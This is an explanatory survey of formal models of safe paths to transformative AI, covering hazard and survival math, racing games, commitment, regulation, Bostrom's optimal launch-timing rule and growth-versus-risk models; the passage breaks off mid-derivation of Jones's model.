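# Formal models of safe paths to transformative AI: timing, races, staged release and regulation

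## The question and the concepts needed to analyse it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the world would be at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Some writers define the end point more narrowly, as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, or as superintelligence, a system far better at that work than anyone. Developers could take many paths to it. They could build as fast as their computers allow or stop for years. They could use a new system privately long before selling it. Rival companies or states could agree on a pace or fail to. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built mathematical models of these paths to find out which lower the chance of catastrophe while still leading to the technology. In most of this work, a catastrophe is an event, such as human extinction,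 that permanently ends everyone's payoffs.

The question became practical in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies publicly called for slower development of the most capable systems (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*). Each company has reason to fear that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead, and critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

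### Paths, and what a model of one contains

A path is a sequence of dated steps. A developer trains a system, tests it, and lets its own staff use it, perhaps to help build the next one. The developer then gives access to selected outside users, and later to everyone. At any point it can pause, either by not training a more capable system or by holding back one it has already finished. In practice the steps overlap, since testing continues after release and staff often use a system before the tests are complete.

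Models include only a little of this. The economists Fudenberg and Koh reduce everything a company does to one number, its capability, and one decision, how fast to raise that number, on a scale from zero (pausing) to one (racing). In an extension, they let a firm's new capability stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment, which separates internal use from release. They also assume that hidden capability creates no danger until deployment. This is a strong assumption, because a system can do damage while only its developer is using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, instead model a "technology path", the level to which a developer has scaled up a technology by each date. The scaling can stand for development or for deployment.

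A model of this kind must specify who is choosing, what they want, what they can see, what is reversible and how danger depends on the steps before it can be solved. The two papers specify these quite differently.

| | Fudenberg and Koh | Koh and Sanguanmoo |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Two rival firms | One developer, subject to a regulator's rules |
| What they want | Profit, until a disaster ends it | The developer gains more than society if the technology is good, or loses less if it is bad |
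| What they observe | Both firms' capabilities and the current level of safety | The developer knows at least as much as the regulator |
| What is reversible | A pause, but not capability already gained | Nothing: the level of the technology never falls |
| Where danger comes from | Capability running ahead of safety | A technology that may turn out to be harmful |

Any of these rows can determine a model's conclusion. For example, if a developer could withdraw a released system without loss, releasing it would be a low-risk experiment, because a mistake would last only until somebody noticed it. If release is permanent, the developer has a reason to wait for evidence first. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish evidence that comes by doing, as the developer scales the technology up, from evidence that comes by waiting, since some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, whatever the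 scale.

Actors' information matters most when they have rivals, because a firm cannot respond to a system it does not know about. The detection lag is the time between a rival's change of course and others learning of it. Nearly all the models discount the future, so a payoff next year counts for somewhat less than the same payoff today. Many also contain an externality, a harm or benefit to others that the actor does not take into account. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits.

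### Hazard, survival and two kinds of risk

The usual way to describe danger over time is the hazard rate, written λ (lambda). It is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. To turn a hazard rate into a chance of surviving to some date t, cut the time up to t into many short intervals. The chance of coming through one interval is 1 minus the hazard rate times the interval's length, and the chance of coming through all of them is the product of these numbers. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches

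S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and the integral is the area under the hazard curve between now and t.

With a hazard of 2% a year for ten years, the area under the hazard curve is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. The probability of survival is then exp(−0.2), or about 0.82, which leaves about an 18% chance of catastrophe. Adding up the yearly figures slightly overstates the risk, at 20%, because a catastrophe can occur in a later year only if the world has survived the earlier ones. The gap grows with time. Over fifty years, the same hazard gives a 63% chance of catastrophe, while addition would give 100%.

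A constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually, because the area under the hazard curve grows without limit. If the hazard instead starts at 2% a year and halves every ten years, the total area over all future time is about 0.29, so the chance that catastrophe never comes is about 75%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state in *Existential Risk and Growth* that long-run survival is possible only if the total area, which they call cumulative risk, is finite. Roughly, this means the world has to keep getting safer. The condition follows from the formula alone, whatever one believes about AI.

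The hazard can come from state risk or transition risk, and the distinction matters throughout the subject. State risk continues for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, and it builds up each year. An example is the danger of living in a world that knows how to make nuclear weapons. Transition risk occurs once, when the world moves to a new level. The standard example is switching on the first superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which calls the one-time kind "step risk". A transition risk of probability p multiplies the chance of survival by 1 − p on the day of the move. A 5% transition risk at the end of the ten years above would cut the chance of survival from 0.82 to about 0.78.

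A pause affects the two differently. In a conference talk on the same work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, wrote transition risk as a hazard that depends on the speed of progress, so that it drops to zero when progress stops. Fudenberg and Koh make the hazard depend on D, the distance by which the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold:

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

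Here λ₀ is a possible jump in the hazard as capability crosses the threshold, and φ(D) is a further hazard that stays the same or rises as the distance D grows. When the firms pause, the hazard continues until safety research, advancing at a constant speed g, closes the distance, which takes a time D/g.

Which description fits AI is debatable. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats superintelligence as a one-time risk, arguing that soon after it arrives, either the catastrophe will have happened or the system will be able to prevent any others. That seems reasonable if there is one decisive moment, but less convincing if there is a long series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last and dangerous for as long as people use it. Two models can give different results on the merits of a pause just because one treats the risk as one-time and the other as ongoing.

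### Equilibrium and the two basic games

A lone decision-maker can compare paths and choose the best one, but when there are rivals, the best path for each depends on what the others do. The standard tool for analysing such situations is the Nash equilibrium, defined by the mathematician John Nash in 1950. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, though the outcome need not be good for any of them.

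The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example of a bad equilibrium. In the original story, two suspects decide separately whether to confess. In the table below, two AI developers, A and B, decide separately whether to stop or race. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers are the ones that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses for the suspects.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B stops | B races |
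|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by stopping. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had stopped. Talking beforehand does not help, because each would gain by breaking a promise to stop. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk.

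The stag hunt looks similar but works differently. It is named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives typical payoffs, which this report adapts by replacing hunting the stag with stopping.

| Stag hunt | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
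| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each of the two actors would rather stop if the other does. Both stopping is an equilibrium, but so is both racing, so A needs assurance that B will stop. If A thinks B will stop with probability q, stopping is worth 4q to A and racing is worth 3, so A should stop only if q is above three quarters. At even odds A should race, even though A would prefer that nobody did. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives a military version in which two generals both think war is undesirable, but each will prepare for peace only if they expect the other to do the same.

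Which game the players are in can depend on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose that winning a race is worth 5, that two racers are equally likely to win, that losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, and that stopping together is worth 3 to each. If racing brings catastrophe with probability 20%, a lone racer expects 0.8 × 5 = 4 and each of two racers expects 2, which is exactly the prisoner's dilemma above. At 50%, a lone racer expects only 2.5, which is less than 3, so the best reply to stopping is to stop and the game is a stag hunt. The game changes when the probability reaches 40%. Analysts still disagree about which game countries are playing over AI.

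### Threats, promises and commitment

In both tables the players move at the same time. When one moves after the other, they can make threats and promises, and Nash's definition is too broad because it allows equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out.

In the Nobel paper's example, two countries claim the same territory. The numbers here are only for illustration. Country B first decides whether to mobilise its army. If it holds back, the two divide the territory by agreement and each gets 2. If B mobilises, country A can give way, which leaves A with 1 and B with 3, or mobilise too, which means war and 0 for both. Suppose A threatens war and B believes it. B then holds back, and this is a Nash equilibrium because B would get 0 instead of 2 by mobilising, and A loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out. But if B did mobilise, A would give way, because it would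 get 1 instead of 0.

The economist Reinhard Selten closed this gap in 1965 with the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every threat and promise would be worth carrying out when the time came. We find it by working backwards from the last move. A would give way at that move. B foresees this and mobilises, so A ends up with a payoff of 1.

A could do better if it had fewer options. If A could visibly and permanently bind itself in advance to answer force with force, B would be choosing between payoffs of 2 and 0 and would hold back. This is called commitment, an idea the economist Thomas Schelling made central to the study of conflict. The usual illustration is a general who burns the bridges behind the troops so that the enemy knows they cannot retreat. A commitment that is easy to reverse has little effect on an opponent. A company's published promise to pause under certain conditions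 is a much weaker commitment than the general's, because the company can rewrite it at will. Commitment is also dangerous, since two sides that irrevocably commit to incompatible demands may end up in a war neither wanted.

Repetition can sometimes substitute for commitment. Suppose the developers in the prisoner's dilemma play repeatedly with no fixed end, and each chooses to stop until the other races, then races in every later round. A player who breaks this arrangement gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in every later round, so it benefits only if the chance of another round is below one half. Developers who watch each other from month to month are in something like this position, though a catastrophe, or a win so large that the loser never recovers, would end the game and remove the threat of future punishment.

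All of this assumes that the players understand the game and reason it through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that people have to learn even the prisoner's dilemma by playing it, and players in a race that can end in catastrophe may not get much practice.

### What a planner would choose, what rivals will do, and what rules could change

Modellers use decision theory to work out what a planner would choose. The planner is an imagined single decision-maker who chooses for everyone, and its choice is the standard for judging the results of competition. This standard is not neutral, because somebody has to decide whose payoffs the planner counts and how heavily it discounts the future. A planner who gives great weight to later generations may choose a different path from one who mostly cares about people now alive.

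Game theory is used to predict what rivals will do, which can differ greatly from what a planner would choose. The two are easy to confuse. If a planner would slow down, one company should not necessarily slow down alone, because its rivals may take the lead. And if everyone races in equilibrium, racing may still be a bad idea.

Mechanism design is the study of rules that would bring the rivals' behaviour closer to the planner's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a planner who adds up the payoffs wants both developers to stop, for a total of 6, but without intervention both race, for a total of 4. Suppose a regulator charges each developer that races a fee of 1.5. Racing against a rival that stops then yields 2.5, less than the 3 from stopping too, but racing against a rival that races yields 0.5, still more than the 0 from stopping. The fee turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag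 hunt, in which each developer still needs assurance that the other will stop. A fee above 2 makes stopping better whatever the rival does.

The example is easy because the regulator can see who is racing and is sure to collect. Koh and Sanguanmoo relax both assumptions. Their developer may know things about the technology that the regulator does not, and the rules can depend only on what the regulator knows. They also ask whether a rule is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would never later have a better rule to switch to. A developer that expects the regulator to relent has little reason to obey, which is the same problem country A has with its threat of war.

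## When one decision-maker should launch a risky system

A planner without rivals mostly has to decide when to launch. Suppose a superintelligent system is ready but may kill everyone. Safety research lowers that risk each year, but people keep dying of other causes while the planner waits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked how long to wait if the only aim is to give people now alive as much life as possible. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, who may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

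### Now or never

The first model has only two options, launching today or never launching. Bostrom puts average remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years, roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

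The general condition uses the yearly hazard of death before launch, m₀, and after a successful launch, m₁. With a constant hazard m, average remaining life is 1/m, so here m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀)

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. If life after launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

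The 97% figure is a poor guide to policy because a planner who refuses to launch today can still launch next year. It also depends on an average, so it can stay high even if few people benefit. If only one survivor in ten received the longer life, survivors would still have an average of 176 years left, and the highest risk at which launching raises life expectancy would be 77%, although the other nine would have taken the risk for no gain. Replying to critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, Bostrom wrote that the model shows only when launching increases life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading.

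### Choosing the date

Now let the planner pick any launch date t, in years from today. If safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, the chance that a launch at date t kills everyone is

P(t) = P₀ exp(−kt)

where P₀ is the risk of launching today and k is the speed of safety progress. The average person can then expect to live for another

E(t) = [1 − exp(−m₀t)]/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × [1 − P(t)]/m₁

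years. The first term is the time lived before launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, consider waiting slightly longer. People die at the rate m₀ during the delay, and each of them loses an expected (1 − P)/m₁ years. On the other side, the launch risk falls at the rate kP, which is worth kP/m₁ years to each person, and everyone gets the ordinary life they live during the delay, at one year per year. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains equal the loss:

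kP/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − P)/m₁

Multiplying through by m₁ and solving for P gives the stopping rule:

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

The planner should wait while the risk is above P* and launch once it is at or below P*. If the risk starts at a higher level P₀, the wait is (1/k) × ln(P₀/P*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose launching today carries a 50% risk and k is 0.10. Then P* is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%, and the risk takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. Roughly a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait, but average remaining life would be about 900 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to 2.5% but leave an average of only about 670 years, because more than half of today's population would have died by then.

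With much faster progress, k = 1, the planner waits about 3 years and launches at a risk of 2.4%. With k = 0.01, P* is 69%, so a 50% risk is already low enough and the planner launches today. Very slow safety progress is therefore a reason to launch sooner in this model, since waiting reduces the risk so little. With no progress, the rule gives the same 97% limit as the first model.

Bostrom derives the same rule in an appendix, but measures progress by the fraction g of the risk that research removes each year, so that k = −ln(1 − g). Progress of "10% a year" thus means k = 0.105 and a wait of 9.4 years instead of 9.5. These are some of Bostrom's results:

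| Risk removed per year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 99% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

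A reader who recomputed the full table for the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found one misprint. The wait at 95% risk and 1% progress should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

The waits in the table are longest when the risk is very high and progress is slow. In the 50% column, raising the rate of progress from 1% to 10% changes the answer from launching today to waiting more than nine years, and nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard of catastrophe. A planner would have to guess k, which affects the answer more than almost anything else in the formula.

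### How much the extra years count

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as this year. With a discount rate ρ (rho), the stopping rule becomes P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀ + ρ), so the planner demands a lower risk before launching. At Bostrom's middle rate of 3% a year, the wait grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The effect is much larger when safety progress is slow. With a 50% risk and 1% progress, the planner waits 29 years instead of launching at once. Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the long life that a successful launch would bring. An expected 1,400 years is worth only about 33 discounted years, while the 40 years people can expect anyway are worth about 18.

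By contrast, a better life after launch shortens the wait. If life after launch is twice as good as life now, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. Further improvements have less and less effect, and even an infinitely good life would leave a wait of about 3.6 years, because the planner still wants to lower the chance of losing it. When the difference in quality is large enough, discounting begins to favour an earlier launch, since delay postpones the better life.

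Bostrom also allows for people valuing an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries. With a typical health-economics estimate of how fast that value declines, the wait goes back up to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is about 21%. None of these adjustments seems to overturn the basic result for moderate rates of safety progress.

The best date also differs between people. With k = 0.10 and a 50% risk again, and no discounting, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait about 13 years, while someone with 10 years left should want to launch within a month. People whose lives are poor or painful also have less to lose. Bostrom therefore argues that a planner who gives extra weight to the worst-off (prioritarianism) would launch earlier than one who weighs everyone equally. He argues this only in words and doesn't calculate how much earlier.

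The best launch date depends on what makes someone badly off. On one view, a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life, and further years add little. The young would then have the stronger claim to protection, and the best date would be much later. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth having mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

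The case for an early launch also weakens if medicine can lengthen lives without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate, so that people had 80 years left on average, the stopping point with k = 0.10 would fall from 19% to about 10%, and the wait starting from a 50% risk would rise to nearly 16 years. If it could give people the full 1,400 years, m₀ would equal m₁ and, without discounting or a difference in quality of life, no launch risk would be worth taking.

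Bostrom calculates how breakthroughs against ageing would change the launch date, but a critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that he never estimates how likely they are. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to place any pause as late as possible. This is a reasonable reply, but he still gives no probability, and he effectively sets it at zero in the main tables.

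### Fast development followed by a short pause

The constant k is a convenience. Researchers will probably learn faster once they can examine the system they are worried about, and then more slowly after they have solved the easier problems. Bostrom represents this with two phases. Phase 1 lasts until a system is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before full deployment, and safety progress during it starts fast and slows down:

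| Part of the pause | Length | Risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Last | no limit | 2% |

On this schedule, the first 1.3 years of the pause remove about 48% of the risk present at its start. At the slower rate, the next five years remove only 23% of the remaining risk. A planner who cares about people alive today therefore has good reason to pause briefly and much less reason to extend the pause. If the system is ready today and carries a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years at the slower rate and 4.1 years at the faster one. If the system is 20 years away and safety work removes 10% of the risk every year until then, a pause of 3.6 months is enough even if launching today would carry a 99% risk.

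Bostrom then lets the planner shorten Phase 1 as well, and sums up the resulting policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose Phase 1 would normally last five years, with the risk falling by 5% a year from an initial 20%. The best plan is to skip Phase 1 if possible, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of the default date.

Many of the recommended pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. These are the points at which Bostrom assumed safety progress would slow down, so the model offers little independent evidence about how long a pause should be. Its more general lesson is that a month of delay is most valuable when safety research is most productive. The case for hurrying through Phase 1 also assumes that the burst of progress in Phase 2 will be just as large however quickly developers get there, but they might arrive with fewer trained researchers and worse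 tools. The plan also requires the developer to be able to stop at the end, which may not be possible if rivals refuse to wait.

In another version, the planner does not know how risky the system is and starts by giving equal probability to seven levels of risk between 1% and 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a further 20%, the planner runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single test barely distinguishes them, but repeated failures do reveal a very dangerous system.

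When the planner can test the system, launching early after good results and waiting after bad ones works better than fixing a launch date in advance. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. The planner is better off in both, though by less than 4% in any scenario, partly because the tests are so weak.

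Even this version assumes a single launch, whereas companies release a series of systems and use them internally first. Bostrom acknowledges this and expects the same considerations to apply to a gradual rollout. That is doubtful if much of the danger comes before the final step. In Gan's model, running each system and training the next are both hazardous, so a pause at the end cannot make up for risks taken earlier.

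Gan studies a policy that reverses Bostrom's order. A laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late needs one-eighth of that power, instead of half, to do the same capability research, and it can put some or all of the rest into safety. In Gan's scenario, based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. One version of the safety-first policy lowers this to 8%, even if safety research is less productive than the scenario assumes.

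Gan accepts that safety research may be more productive later, as Bostrom expects. The disagreement about when to pause is therefore partly an empirical one about how much more productive safety research becomes once the final system exists, and how much danger there is before then.

### How a pause can do harm

In all these models, the only downside of a pause is delay. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a real pause could make things worse. A pause that comes too early may look pointless afterwards and make people less willing to pause when it would help. Development may move to less careful companies or less cooperative states. If the rules exempt national security, it may move into the military, where there is less public oversight. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while nobody trains large systems, so that capability jumps when the pause ends and society has had no practice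 with the stages in between. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

The dangers of a pause depend on who is pausing. A company that uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions needs no new regulator, and its pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive but notes that current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more risk of bureaucracy and misuse of power. A global ban with strict verification could stop development from moving to less careful countries, but it would require a strong enforcement system and leave nowhere for development to continue if the ban lasted too long.

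One critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that several items on Bostrom's list describe failed pauses, in which development never really stops. That is right, but a planner choosing a policy has to count the chance that it fails. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items, so the list cannot show that pausing is a mistake on balance, and he draws no policy conclusion from it.

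### When future people count

Everything above assumes a person-affecting standard, under which only the interests of people who exist now matter. An impersonal standard also counts people whose birth depends on what the planner does. Extinction is far worse under the impersonal standard because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

The person-affecting standard has serious defenders. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a version in which an act's permissibility depends only on how it would affect particular people. On this view, failing to rescue a drowning stranger wrongs that stranger, but nobody has a complaint if we decide not to create a happy person. The philosopher Elliott Thornley likewise attributes the appeal of such views to the thought that declining to create a new person leaves no existing person worse off.

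Critics of Bostrom's paper think the standard gives absurd results here. One argued in the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discussion that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have risked everything for slim chances of immortality and probably died out. Another pointed out that in the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would surely see a difference, since in the second case the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the standard may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth knowing what each part implies.

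A simpler timing model from 2021, which Bostrom attributes to Binder, shows what the impersonal standard implies. It compares the one-time risk of launching with the background risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which a successful launch is supposed to end. If the background hazard is λ a year, the chance that humanity survives both is

exp(−λt) × [1 − P(t)]

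This is highest when the chance of a successful launch is growing, in proportion to its size, at exactly the rate λ. With the same exponential safety progress as before, that happens when

P* = λ/(λ + k)

Bostrom's rule is nearly identical to Binder's. If life after launch had no natural end, m₁ would be zero and Bostrom's P* would be m₀/(m₀ + k). The two formulas would then differ only in the hazard of waiting. Bostrom uses the 2.5% yearly chance that an average person dies, while Binder uses the much smaller chance that humanity does. With k = 0.10, replacing the 1,400 years with infinity raises the stopping point only from 19.4% to 20%, so the choice of 1,400, which has been criticized as arbitrary, matters little.

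The next table applies both rules to a 50% risk today with k = 0.10. The three background hazards are illustrative.

| What the planner protects | Yearly hazard of waiting | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of existing people | 2.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| Survival of humanity | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| Survival of humanity | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Survival of humanity | 0.01% | 0.1% | 62 years |

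The difference remains when progress slows down, which matters because steady progress for 39 years may be too much to expect. Under Bostrom's schedule for a system that is ready today, with a 20% initial risk and the slower rate in the third part of the pause, a planner who counts only existing people pauses for 1.3 years. A planner who wants to maximise humanity's chance of survival should wait about 33 years, until the risk is below 5%, if the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The recommendation of a short pause therefore depends heavily on leaving out future people. An impersonal planner should still launch eventually if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, since waiting forever would then make extinction certain.

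Under the same rule, a single actor that cares mostly about itself might launch too soon. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the system's risk fell to 9%, when humanity's interest might require waiting until it fell to 1%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 15% to 5% could then do harm by leading that government to launch too early.

Existing people may also care about the future for its own sake. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy life-years leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy or for the world not to end. Bostrom had argued that people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, because the old care about the young and the young care about the old, but this covers only relatives who are already alive. He agreed that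 the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis that he did not attempt in the paper.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and notes that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Haggstrom would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches. Bostrom answered a similar objection from Kulveit by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the odds. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not settle who may act on it. The comparison with surgery is weakest on that question, because a patient who consents to an operation risks only their own life.

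One participant in the discussion recalculated the launch date for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to protect future generations. With a risk that is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. For people willing to give up half their life expectancy, the wait was at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table.

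## How fast to advance when existing technology is already dangerous

Binder's rule uses a fixed number for the danger of waiting, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner model it as a state risk that depends on the technology the world already has. If the world stops advancing, it keeps the hazard it had at that point, so it cannot last forever. They therefore ask how fast technology as a whole should advance to give civilization the best chance of surviving.

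### Less time at each dangerous level

Write A for the level of technology and λ(A) for the yearly hazard at that level. If technology never falls back, the world passes through each level once, and each level adds its hazard multiplied by the time spent there. The total area under the hazard curve is then

X = ∫ λ(A)/Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed of progress at level A. Because speed is in the denominator, moving faster through any range of levels lowers X, even where the hazard is rising. The exception is a world in which X is infinite, where a temporary burst of speed changes nothing because catastrophe is certain anyway.

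Suppose the world has to pass through two dangerous levels before it reaches a safe one. At normal speed it spends 50 years at the first, where the hazard is 0.2% a year, and 20 years at the second, where it is 1% a year.

| Speed | Years at first level | Years at second level | X | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 25 | 10 | 0.15 | 14% |
| Normal | 50 | 20 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Half | 100 | 40 | 0.60 | 45% |
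| Stop at the first level | no limit | 0 | no limit | 100% eventually |

The benefit of speed takes a long time to appear. After 50 years, the chance that the world has ended is 14% at the faster speed and 10% at normal speed, because the slower world has not yet entered the second level. Stopping looks better for even longer, since the risk from standing still takes 150 years to reach 26%. A planner who cares only about the next few decades could reasonably prefer to slow down.

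### Why richer societies might be safer

The argument so far assumes that some later level is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main reason to expect one is that richer people will give up more for safety. In their model, A is also the most that people could consume. A planner chooses a share x of it to consume and gives up the rest to reduce risk, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is

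λ = λ₀A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

where λ₀ is a constant, α measures how strongly new technology raises the hazard if nobody gives anything up, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. The condition β > α means that a society could make itself safer by holding its consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety.

How much consumption the planner will want to give up for safety depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, doubling people's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and if γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. While people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. As they grow richer, an extra dollar matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call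 this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists draw for pollution.

In this model, civilization has a chance of lasting forever only if γ is above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep the cumulative hazard X finite. Several macroeconomic estimates put γ above 1, and the paper's main example uses 1.5, with growth of 2% a year and a present hazard of 0.1%. The hazard then rises for about another 25 years before it declines, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would lower X by 0.011 and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This is a small gain for ten years of progress, but people would not have to give up anything for it if the leap also made them richer.

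There is less evidence that societies actually shift from growth towards safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this idea as consistent with data, and gives the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as an example. But people can see and feel pollution and bad weather, and it is less clear whether they will pay as readily to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

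### When speed itself is dangerous

To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by a power of the speed of progress:

λ = Ȧ^ζ f(A, x)

where f covers everything else. A unit of progress takes 1/Ȧ years, so it adds Ȧ^(ζ−1) f to X. If ζ (zeta) is 1, speed cancels out. Doing a fixed series of dangerous experiments sooner is then like playing the same rounds of Russian roulette in less time. If ζ is above 1, the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, which means that doubling the rate more than doubles the yearly hazard. Faster progress then raises transition risk, perhaps because researchers start the next experiment before they have understood the last one.

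The latest version of the paper combines the two kinds of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, that a convex hazard can limit the safest growth rate, but that this rate stays positive if there is any state risk. They add in the abstract that the rate "may easily be high", and that below it, faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk.

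A positive rate may still be slower than today's. In the two-level example, let v be speed as a multiple of normal, and add a transition risk with ζ = 2 that contributes b to X at normal speed. The total becomes

X = 0.3/v + bv

which is lowest at v = √(0.3/b). If b is 0.075, the world should move twice as fast as normal. If b is 0.3, normal speed is best, and if b is 1.2, the world should halve its speed. The theorem rules out stopping forever, but whether to speed up or slow down depends on the size of b, which nobody knows.

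### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure success by the chance of survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how much of that chance a planner should give up for a higher standard of living. In the simplest version, an AI makes consumption grow at rate g while it runs but carries a constant extinction hazard λ. The planner chooses how many years T to run it. Humanity survives with probability exp(−λT), and if it does, people keep the higher consumption forever.

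Running the AI for another year is worth it while the extra growth exceeds the expected loss of life, and the planner should stop when

v(c) = g/λ

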